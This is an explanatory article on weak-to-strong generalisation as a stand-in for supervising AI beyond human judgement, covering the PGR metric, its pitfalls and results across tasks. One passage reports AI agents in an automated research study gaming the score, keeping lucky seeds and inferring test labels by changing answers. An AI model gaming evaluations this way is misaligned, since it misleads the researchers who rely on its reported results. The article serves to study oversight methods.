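# Weak-to-strong generalisation in classification and in reward models of human preferences

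## What weak-to-strong generalisation is

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable AI model, trained only on the answers of a less capable model, is more accurate than that weaker model. Researchers study it mainly because it resembles a problem in AI safety. Developers shape language models' behaviour largely by asking people to judge the models' outputs, then training the models towards the outputs that people rated well. This method depends on judges who can tell good outputs from bad. As the tasks get harder, such judges become scarce and slow, and past some point there may be none.

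Competitive programming already has a shortage of people qualified to check models' work. For *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of how language models solve contest problems, a medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics checked the models' written explanations of their solutions. Typically, only elite competitors are qualified to do this, such as world finalists in the ICPC (the main university programming contest), and annotation at that level can take several hours. Judges who cannot check the substance of an answer tend to rely on its surface features. In the human evaluations behind *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), an analysis of errors in exchanges between people and language models, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and they reported an overwhelming mental load. Training on such judgements would push a model towards long,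 formal, well-referenced answers whether or not they were true.

### A small model in place of the human

This problem is hard to test directly because if nobody can judge the outputs, nobody can score the experiment. To get round this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the system that the human supervises. They had in mind a future assistant that hands over a million lines of complicated code, when its overseers cannot reliably tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of 14 December 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, described people in that position as "weak supervisors".

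The substitution works because researchers can choose a task that people already know how to mark. They train the small model on correct answers, then have it answer new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They train the large model only on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, they use correct answers to score both models on a separate test.

The small model is the *weak supervisor* and the large model is the *strong student*. The *reference labels* are the answers treated as correct. A second copy of the large model, trained on the reference labels instead, is the *strong ceiling*, which serves as an upper comparison. Researchers usually report results as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes.

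Burns and colleagues ran the comparison with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language-classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the human preference comparisons OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by widely varying margins. Those models are now obsolete, but Anthropic used the same design in 2026 with two open models from the Qwen family, a supervisor with about half a billion parameters and a student with about four billion. Much of the design's value for safety depends on whether small models make the same kinds of errors as people, which is a separate question.

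### Pretraining, finetuning and human feedback

A language model gets most of its abilities from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. *Finetuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Each example has a *label*, the answer the model is trained to give. A *hard label* is yes or no. A *soft label* is the probability the supervisor assigns to yes, such as 0.8. Soft labels carry more information because they distinguish confident answers from guesses.

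*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgements to shape a model's behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores responses. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. No person reads the individual responses in this last step, so the reward model's errors about human preferences become part of the training signal.

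Weak supervision would affect the reward model, so Burns and colleagues tested that model by measuring how often a student's scores agreed with human choices. They left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow, so their preference results measure how well the reward model judges responses, but not how an assistant would behave after training against it.

### Why a student might beat its teacher, and why it might not

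The result seems surprising because *naive finetuning*, the simplest way to run the experiment, trains the student to match the supervisor's labels with the ordinary loss and no correction for errors. A student that did this perfectly would reproduce every mistake and perform only as well as its supervisor, giving a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that the effect depends on the student not being too good at the task it trains on.

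There is reason for optimism because the student is a large pretrained model that has already learned a great deal about science, sentiment, code and manners. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code, which should also have some internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the weak labels only need to indicate which of the many things the model already represents is the intended one, rather than teach the task.

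Suppose, for example, that a supervisor marks science answers with 75% accuracy, and most of its mistakes come from favouring long answers. A student trained on its labels could learn the rule "the answer is right", which fits three quarters of them. It could also learn "the answer is right, or it is long enough to pass for right", which fits nearly all of them. The second rule therefore gives a lower training loss. But the student may have already learned in pretraining to distinguish true scientific statements from false ones, and have learned nothing that matches the supervisor's habit as closely. It then needs only a small adjustment to learn the first rule, but more examples and more training to learn the second. If training stops while the student is near the first rule, its accuracy will be well above 75%.

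EleutherAI explains the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, but the student begins with a higher prior on the truth. The prior favours concepts with high *salience*, which is how readily a concept can be drawn out of what a pretrained model already represents.

None of this guarantees that the student will outperform its supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, naive finetuning would teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and the advantage in the example above would disappear. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on filtering out unreliable weak labels, gives two reasons why students fall short. The student learns the errors in the labels unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. The supervisor may also miss part of the task. For instance, if a supervisor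 has no representation of sarcasm, its labels never depend on sarcasm, so a student can't learn from them that sarcasm matters.

Theorists mostly attribute the gains to some advantage the student has over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the proposals by the advantage they assume: greater capacity, heavier or different regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated fits), or a training run that stops before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors.

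### Questions with answers, and preferences without them

Most experiments use one of two kinds of task. The first is a yes-or-no question with a right answer. For example, if the question is "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", the label is yes when the proposed answer is "carbon dioxide" and no when it is "oxygen". Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice datasets into this form by pairing each question with one candidate answer at a time, and they balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%.

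The second kind is a *preference pair*, two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. Suppose someone asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise, and both replies correctly explain that the water was too hot and killed the yeast. One reply adds that most people work this out on their first attempt, and a human labeller picks the other. A model that checked only for accuracy could not distinguish the two, because they give the same correct explanation.

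| | Yes-or-no question | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A question with one proposed answer | A prompt with two replies |
| Model's output | Probability that the answer is right | A score for each reply |
| Weak label | The supervisor's probability of "yes" | The supervisor's probability that a given reply is better |
| Reference label | The dataset's answer key | A human labeller's choice |

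The bottom row matters most for reading results. Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Labellers choose the preferred response over one alternative, so it is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both responses may be right or both wrong. Sensible people can also disagree about which poem is better. A strong ceiling on preference data therefore measures agreement with particular labellers, and some of its errors reflect disagreement among people that no model could remove.

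### From scores to preferences

A reward model scores replies one at a time, while the labels concern pairs, so something has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, the expression simplifies to

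P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the kinder reply about the bread scores 1.5 and the condescending one 0.5, the difference is 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the kinder reply about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its early assistant InstructGPT, the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

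To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the kinder reply and 1.31 if the labeller chose the condescending one. In the second case, training would push the two scores much harder, and towards the opposite order.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's prediction replaces the human choice. Burns and colleagues scored both replies with the weak reward model, applied the sigmoid to the difference, and used the resulting probability as a soft label. This label trains the student to match the size of the difference between the supervisor's scores, as well as which reply scored higher.

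The true difference in quality between two responses is called the *margin*. When the margin is small, a small scoring error can reverse the label. Suppose accurate scoring would put the kinder reply 0.2 ahead, which the formula converts to a 55% preference, but the supervisor's difference is off by 0.3 in the wrong direction. The difference becomes −0.1, the probability falls to 47.5%, and the label favours the condescending reply. With a margin of 2, the same error lowers the probability from 88% to 85%, and the label still favours the better reply.

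### How it differs from distillation and from noisy labels

Training one model on another's outputs is an old technique, and usually the stronger model does the teaching. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small model on the soft predictions of a large one, so that the small model would inherit much of what the large one had learned. Developers now routinely use this method, called distillation, to make models that are cheaper to run. Weak-to-strong training works in almost the same way, but its goal is for the student to outperform its teacher, whereas a distilled student only needs to come close.

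Burns and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher. They note that in both, the student started from random weights and also had access to reference labels. In their own design, the strong student is pretrained and sees only the weak labels.

Research on noisy labels is the other closely related field. Much of it deals with random errors, which are comparatively easy to overcome. If one label in five is flipped at random, most labels are still correct on every type of question, so a model with enough data can learn the correct pattern despite the flips. A weak supervisor's errors, however, depend on the example. It may fail on long passages, on negation, or on every question that needs two steps of reasoning, and the student can learn these patterns of error too.

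Burns and colleagues tested how the type of label error affects the student, using artificial labels for a set of science questions and simple classifiers built on a language model's internal representations. When they flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it had trained on. They then trained the student on equally accurate labels from a supervisor that saw only some of the student's features, so the student could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's predictions. This time the student improved very little on its supervisor.

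## Running the comparison and measuring recovery

A weak-to-strong experiment consists of three training runs and a test. Small choices at each step can change the result substantially, so readers need to know those choices to judge a published figure.

### Preparing the data and the supervisor

The first step is to choose a task on which the two models differ enough for recovery to be meaningful. In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two Qwen models with a substantial performance gap and a supervisor that did better than guessing. They also wanted models small enough to finetune in under two hours. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left nothing to recover.

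Burns and colleagues then split each training set in half. They train the supervisor on the first half with reference labels, then use it to label the second half for the student. The halves have to be separate because a model tends to memorise the labels in its finetuning data. If the supervisor labelled the same examples it was trained on, its labels would be far more accurate than its labels for new examples, and the student would in effect be training on reference labels.

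Related examples can leak answers in the same way. If a supervisor has trained on an example that marks "carbon dioxide" as the correct answer to the earlier photosynthesis question, it can infer that "oxygen" is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore kept all examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half.

The experimenter must next choose how the model gives its answer. A pretrained language model ends in an unembedding layer, which scores every word or word fragment that could come next. For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with a linear head that has two outputs, one per answer. They copied the head's starting weights from those for the tokens "0" and "1" so that the head did not have to be learned from scratch. The experimenter can read a probability directly from this head without interpreting generated text.

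A reward model's head has only one output, so comparing two replies takes two forward passes, one for the prompt with each reply. Showing the model both replies at once and asking which is better takes a single pass, but the answer may depend on which reply comes first. Some methods that Wen and colleagues describe run each pair in both orders and average the results. Scoring the replies separately avoids this problem, because swapping them only changes the sign of the difference between their scores. It also gives each reply a score of its own, which reinforcement learning needs.

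Burns and colleagues used these settings:

| | Yes-or-no classification | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | Two outputs | One output, two forward passes per pair |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 2 | 1 |
| Batch size (examples per weight update) | 32 | 220 |
| Weak labels | Soft | Soft |
| Early stopping | On weak validation labels | None |

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) kept the classification settings for their experiments on open models and drew at most 20,000 examples per task before the split. EleutherAI trained for three epochs and updated only a small set of added weights. Each extra epoch helps the student learn the task but also gives it more time to fit the supervisor's mistakes, so results from different training setups are not strictly comparable.

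### Weak labels, student and ceiling

The trained supervisor now labels the second half, and the experimenter chooses between soft and hard labels. If *w* is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and *p* is the student's, the usual loss on one example is

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals w. A soft label of 0.55 therefore pulls the student towards 0.55, while the rounded label pulls it towards 1. When the supervisor is only just on the wrong side, the soft label does little damage and the hard one does as much as a confident mistake would.

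This argument for soft labels assumes that the supervisor's probabilities are roughly accurate. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors were typically well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. For chess puzzles, where the answer is a move, they used the supervisor's most likely move as a hard label. The supervisor's predictions on the test set are also worth saving, because they can be used later to measure how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes.

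The student is a fresh copy of the large pretrained model, trained on the second half with the weak labels. In classification, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring agreement with weak labels on a separate validation set. This rule is fair because it uses only what a weak supervisor could provide, but it favours the version of the student that agrees most with the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. Stopping when accuracy on reference labels peaks would give a better score, but it would use answers that the experiment assumes nobody has.

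The same objection applies to tuning the learning rate, or anything else, against reference labels, though such tuning is hard to avoid completely. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against reference labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they tuned only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model.

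Ideally, the ceiling trains on the same examples and with the same settings as the student, so that only the labels differ. The code that Burns and colleagues released uses one set of models trained on reference labels as both supervisors and ceilings, so the ceiling trains on the supervisor's half of the data. This should hardly matter when the halves are large and random, but it could with only a few hundred examples, and a ceiling that happened to train badly would make the student look better than it is.

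### Testing the three models

The experimenter then tests all three models on the same examples and scores them against reference labels. It is also useful, and takes little extra work, to test the large model with a prompt and no finetuning, a baseline that Wen and colleagues included. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. A student can therefore beat its supervisor, and have a positive PGR, even though the weak labels made it worse at the task.

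Burns and colleagues scored classification by accuracy. EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold for labelling an answer correct, so a student that ranks answers well but labels too many of them correct does better on it than on accuracy. The same three models can therefore have different PGRs under the two measures.

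Testing too often also makes the result unreliable. Wen and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods and let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. They also worked out test labels directly by changing the answer to one question and checking whether PGR went up. The researchers judged that the test set had in essence become a validation set. Human researchers do a milder version of the same thing when they keep whichever variant scores best. The remedy in both cases is a final test on a dataset not used in development.

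### The performance gap recovered

PGR puts the three scores into one number:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 68% and the ceiling 76%. The student gained 8 points out of a possible 16, so PGR is 8/16 = 0.5. On another task the supervisor scores 64%, the student 65% and the ceiling 74%. The student gained 1 point out of a possible 10, so PGR is 0.1. The students' accuracies are only 3 points apart, but the first student closed half of its gap and the second closed a tenth.

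PGR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when a student does worse than its supervisor, as happened for 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where supervisors labelled images unlike those they had trained on. PGR rises above 1 when a student beats the ceiling, which can happen because the ceiling is another trained model and not the best possible one.

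### How PGR misleads

PGR is useless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1537.5% for one reward model. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%. On a test set of 1,222 pairs, the ceiling's lead of 0.08 points over the supervisor is about one pair, and both models' accuracies varied far more than that between random seeds. The PGR is so large because the student's modest gain of 1.23 points, about 15 pairs, is divided by that one-pair gap.

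The same study reports a PGR of −1315.4%, from a supervisor at 71.05%, a ceiling at 71.31% and a student at 67.63%. The student did score 3.4 points below its supervisor, and that difference describes the failure much better than the ratio does. Le and colleagues warn that PGR can take extreme values when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, and they also report differences in accuracy.

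PGR also changes sign if the ceiling falls below the supervisor. With a supervisor at 70%, a ceiling at 69% and a student at 68%, PGR is −2/−1 = 2, a high score even though the student is the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the metric as invalid in such cases, and the plotting code from Burns and colleagues omits them.

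Leaving them out doesn't fully solve the problem, because cases where the ceiling is ahead by a single test example remain. That is a good reason to report medians, as the same code does. If nine tasks have a PGR of 0.4 and a tenth has 15.4, the mean is 1.9 but the median is 0.4.

A different problem arises when a training method improves the large model whatever labels it gets. Burns and colleagues found this when they gave reward-model students an extra round of ordinary text prediction on the conversations in the preference data, ignoring which replies people had preferred. The extra round helped the students, but it also helped models trained on reference labels. Burns and colleagues therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra round before calculating PGR.

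For example, suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 64% and the ceiling is 70%, which gives a PGR of 0.4. The extra step then raises the student to 67% and the ceiling to 74%. PGR is 7/10 = 0.7 against the old ceiling, but 7/14 = 0.5 against the new one. Of the apparent gain of 0.3, 0.2 came from a better large model and only 0.1 from better use of weak labels.

PGR also doesn't measure how good the student is in absolute terms. Lang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on SciQ, a set of science questions, with two different supervisors. With the old and very small GPT-2 as supervisor, naive finetuning recovered 46% of the gap and the student reached 77.9% accuracy. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, it recovered 45% and the student reached 88.1%. The two PGRs are almost identical, but the first student made nearly twice as many mistakes. The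 mismatch can be worse on a hard task. If the supervisor's accuracy is 52%, the student's is 59% and the ceiling is 60%, PGR is 0.875 even though the student is wrong 41% of the time.

### Errors in the test labels

Human preference labels contain errors, unlike the test labels considered so far, and the effect on PGR depends on the kind of error.

The simplest case is random noise. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability *q*, independently of everything else, and a model's true accuracy is *a*. The model scores a point either when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. With two possible answers, its expected measured accuracy is

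a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a.

The constant term q is the same for every model, so it cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another. Every difference is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2q, which cancels in PGR because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With q = 0.2, a perfect model would score only 80% on this test, and the true accuracies of 60%, 68% and 76% would be measured as 56%, 60.8% and 65.6%. The gap falls from 16 points to 9.6 and the student's gain from 8 to 4.8, but PGR is still 0.5.

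Flipped labels do make the measurement less precise. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. Flipping labels therefore doesn't change the number of questions on which the models disagree, which largely determines the sampling error. If the models disagree on a fraction *d* of *n* test questions and their measured accuracies differ by *D*, the standard error of that difference is √((d − D²)/n).

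With 1,000 questions and disagreement on a quarter of them, the standard error is about 1.5 points on the true gap of 16 and about 1.6 points on the noisy gap of 9.6, so it rises from 9% of the gap to 16%. To restore the original precision, the experimenter needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many test questions, or 2.8 times as many when q is 0.2.

The cancellation requires the noise rate to be the same for all pairs, and in preference data it probably isn't, since people make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose that, for the same three models, the student's 8-point gain comes entirely from clear pairs that nobody mislabels. The ceiling makes that gain too, plus another 8 points on close pairs where q is 0.4. The student's gain is measured in full, but only a fifth of the ceiling's extra 8 points, or 1.6 points, appears in the test results. The measured gap is 9.6 points, so PGR is 8/9.6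 = 0.83 instead of 0.5.

Systematic bias does more damage because a model can learn it. Suppose the worse reply flatters the user in 20 of every 100 pairs, and labellers always choose it. The same labellers produced the ceiling model's training data, so that model learns to favour flattery. The supervisor is too weak to have learned this preference, and chooses the flattering reply in half of these pairs. The student mostly chooses the better reply.

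| | Correct on the 80 ordinary pairs | Agrees with labellers on the 20 flattery pairs | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 56 | 10 | 66% | 66% |
| Student | 64 | 6 | 70% | 78% |
| Ceiling | 68 | 16 | 84% | 72% |

The student is the best of the three models by true quality, 6 points ahead of the ceiling, but its measured PGR is 4/18, or 0.22, which looks like poor recovery. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the PGR estimate more precise without removing the bias. Bias can also favour the student. If the supervisor had picked up some of the habit and the student exaggerated it, the student's measured accuracy could rise while its judgement got worse.

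Agreement between labellers helps estimate random noise but not shared bias. Two people who each make independent errors with probability q agree with probability (1 − q)² + q², so agreement of 68% suggests that q is about 0.2. If both people favour flattering answers, they agree more often, and their labels look more accurate than they are. Detecting a shared bias requires labels from people who don't have it, such as experts who relabel a sample of the test set.

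### Checking a reported PGR

- Find the three accuracies behind the ratio. If the paper doesn't give them, the PGR can't be interpreted.
- Compare the gap between supervisor and ceiling with its standard error. As a rough rule, if the gap is less than about four standard errors, ignore the ratio and read the differences in points.
- Check that the ceiling had the same amount of data, the same settings and any extra training steps that the student had.
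- Look for reference labels that got in before the final test, through early stopping, tuning or the choice of the best seed.
- See whether the student beats the same large model working from a prompt alone.
- If the figure is an average over tasks, check whether it is a mean or a median, and what happened to tasks where the supervisor beat the ceiling.
- For preference data, find out who labelled the test set, and whether the same people labelled the training data.

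## Recovery on tasks with a right answer

How much of the gap a student recovers depends heavily on the task, even among tasks with an answer key. The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues are still a useful starting point because they applied naive finetuning to many supervisor-student pairs. Later studies have used fewer pairs but harder tasks.

### Language classification

The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, PGR was above 20%. For the largest students, it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

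The rise in PGR with student size is the more encouraging trend for safety, because human overseers will not improve as fast as models do. A larger student also has a higher ceiling, so with the same supervisor it must score higher just to keep the same PGR. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 63% and the ceiling is 70%, PGR is 0.3. A larger student with a ceiling of 80% must reach 66% to match that.

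Burns and colleagues give two figures for recovery across the widest gap between supervisor and student. Their introduction says that recovery is typically about half when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. Later they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and an appendix puts it at around 20%. Both figures seem to refer to the same pair of models, because the paper reports the same result for an improved training method, nearly 80%, alongside each. If "GPT-2-level" instead covered several small supervisors, some of them better than the smallest, the figures would be compatible. The lower figure is safer to quote for the widest gap because the paper specifies the statistic and the pair of models. "About half" fairly describes recovery by the largest students across the whole range of supervisors.

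For confidentiality, the researchers replaced the datasets' names with numbers in their charts, so readers can't tell which kinds of classification had the highest recovery, or whether ethics questions, for example, had lower recovery than science questions.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models from two different families, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. The effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models, or on the supervisor and student coming from the same family.

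The gap between teacher and student in this replication was modest, though. The student had 16 times as many parameters, which EleutherAI roughly equates to about 250 times the compute, whereas the GPT-4 experiments spanned a factor of ten million in compute. EleutherAI's standard setup also included a confidence loss, an extra training term that favours the student's own predictions, so its main results do not come from naive finetuning. The term probably wasn't responsible for the positive results, since a separate comparison found only weak evidence that it helped at this scale.

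### What prompting achieves without finetuning

A high PGR may mean only that the student's ability at the task was easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues checked this by prompting models on seven of the language datasets. Some prompts contained only an instruction, such as to answer 1 if the proposed answer to a science question was correct and 0 otherwise. Others added five examples with reference labels. Small models did poorly with both kinds of prompt, but for the largest models, five examples worked about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks.

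The researchers then replaced the labels in the five examples with a weak supervisor's labels. Accuracy fell, so wrong labels do harm in a prompt too, but the largest students did at least as well with five weakly labelled examples as after naive finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better than either.

At this scale, five examples were often enough to show the student which question to answer. Burns and colleagues suspect that many of these tasks appeared in the pretraining data, for example as questions on online forums, and that this helps prompting more than it helps finetuning. Recovery could be lower on tasks that people have never written about.

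### Chess puzzles

In the chess experiments, the model received the moves of a game so far and had to write the next move. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the best move. The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.

PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students had lower PGR, the reverse of the trend in language classification.

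The answer format may explain part of the difference. On a balanced yes-or-no task, any supervisor that beats guessing gets more than half of its labels right, and its soft labels show where it was unsure. A chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves, so a poor supervisor can be wrong on most puzzles, and its hard labels didn't show where it was unsure. Chess students also had longer to learn the supervisor's mistakes, because they trained for five epochs without early stopping, while classification students trained for two epochs with early stopping. Since these differences occur together, the results don't show how much the format matters by itself.

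The pretraining data included chess games in the same notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a good club player. A large model could therefore solve many puzzles *zero-shot*, meaning without finetuning or examples, and larger models solved more. Students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than this strong zero-shot baseline.

This also helps explain why PGR fell with student size. With a weak supervisor, the students' accuracy levelled off as they grew, while the ceiling kept rising. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student solves 30% and the ceiling is 45%. PGR is then 0.4. If a larger model's ceiling is 60% and its student still solves 30%, PGR drops to 0.25. Burns and colleagues got better results by training a series of models of intermediate size, each on labels from the one before.

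### Images

The language models' pretraining data may have contained the answers to some of the test questions, or something close to them. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor and two DINO models as the students. The DINO models had been pretrained only on images, with no classification labels.

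The researchers left the students' weights unchanged and trained only a *linear probe*, a simple classifier whose input is the student's internal representation of an image. They trained the probes on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

| | Smaller student (ResNet-50) | Larger student (ViT-B/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
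| PGR | 4.1/7.1, about 58% | 7.6/18.3, about 41% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model learned without labels. The larger student gained nearly twice as many points as the smaller one, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher. It fell 10.7 points short of that ceiling, compared with 3 points for the smaller student. Two students are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since the smaller one's probe trained for 20 epochs and the larger one's for five.

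### Written solutions to mathematics problems

In all the experiments so far, the weak label was a single answer. For mathematics, a supervisor can instead provide a whole worked solution. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used small Qwen models as supervisors, after reinforcement learning had taught them to reason step by step. The supervisors wrote solutions to competition problems, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics trained on these. For the ceiling, the researchers used the same large model after reinforcement learning with an answer key. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the scores were:

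| | 0.5-billion supervisor | 1.5-billion supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Large model before training | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Student, trained on all solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student, trained only on solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Ceiling | 80.2% | 80.2% |

PGR was 58% with the better supervisor and all its solutions, and 41% with the smaller supervisor. Training with the smaller supervisor lowered the large model's score to 8.2 points below that of the untrained model. PGR was still positive only because the supervisor was so much worse.

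The paper's best-known figure, recovery of about 94%, comes from the version that kept only solutions with correct final answers. Selecting those solutions requires an answer key, so the result doesn't show what weak supervision can do alone. The same version has a PGR of 117% on a second test, AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems, of which the student solved 25 and the ceiling model solved 23.

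Whether the supervisor's solutions were correct made little difference to the student's score. A student trained only on the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor's wrong solutions scored 70.2% on MATH500, a point below the student trained on all of them. A 32-billion-parameter supervisor with no reasoning training produced a worse student, which scored 67.2%. In one example, the supervisor's solution was well structured but contained arithmetic errors. The student kept the structure and corrected the arithmetic, and its answer was about three times as long as the untrained model's. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to work through a problem at length, which a weak model can demonstrate even when it gets the answer wrong.

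### Unreliable rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually depends on a *verifier*, a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the effect of errors in the key. For a chosen share of about 2,000 training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer.

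Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the training answers wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half of the answers were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, so the model was learning wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. To test this, they trained a Llama model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then finetuned it on worked reasoning. After that, it too improved with 70% of the answers wrong. This fits the idea that a student can resist bad labels when it already represents the right concept well. However, the test was limited to problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts, so correct solutions were always within its reach.

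Results were much worse without any answer key. One substitute is to reward the answer that the model gives most often, and another is to reward answers about which it is confident. Rewarding the most frequent answer helped only Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, when its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. *VI-CuRL* (2026) reports similar collapses, often to nearly 0% accuracy on harder problems, and prevents them with a curriculum guided by the model's confidence. In these failures the model was in effect supervising itself, so no independent signal corrected it when its answers drifted.

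Other recent work keeps a correct verifier and uses a weaker model as a guide. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, first measured how reinforcement learning had changed a four-billion-parameter model's preferences over the next token. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter student with its own verifier. At each step, they enlarged the part of the student's update along the direction of the smaller model's change, whether the update pointed the same way or the opposite way. When the verifier's feedback produced no update, the smaller model had no effect.

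The student reached the smaller model's level with 33–67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, then surpassed it. A student trained to match the smaller model levelled off instead. *Allspark* (2026) describes several other methods that transfer what a weak model learned rather than all of its behaviour. In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026), the weaker model contributes even less. It proposes short branches in a solution, the stronger model completes them, and a verifier judges the outcome. These methods make learning faster or widen the search for solutions, but the verifier still decides what is correct, so they don't show how well a weak supervisor could replace an answer key.

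*PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a way to transfer behaviour from a weaker coding model to a stronger one without training the stronger one. A nine-billion-parameter model, trained to repair programs with small edits, writes out its reasoning, and a larger model continues from that text. The larger models were already better at producing correct repairs, but with this reasoning they changed fewer lines. A weak model can therefore pass on a way of working to more capable models.

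### Several abilities at once

An assistant needs many skills, and poor labels for one might damage the others. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested this in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using eight datasets that included arithmetic word problems, planning, fact-checking and science questions. They used models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each model supervised the next size up.

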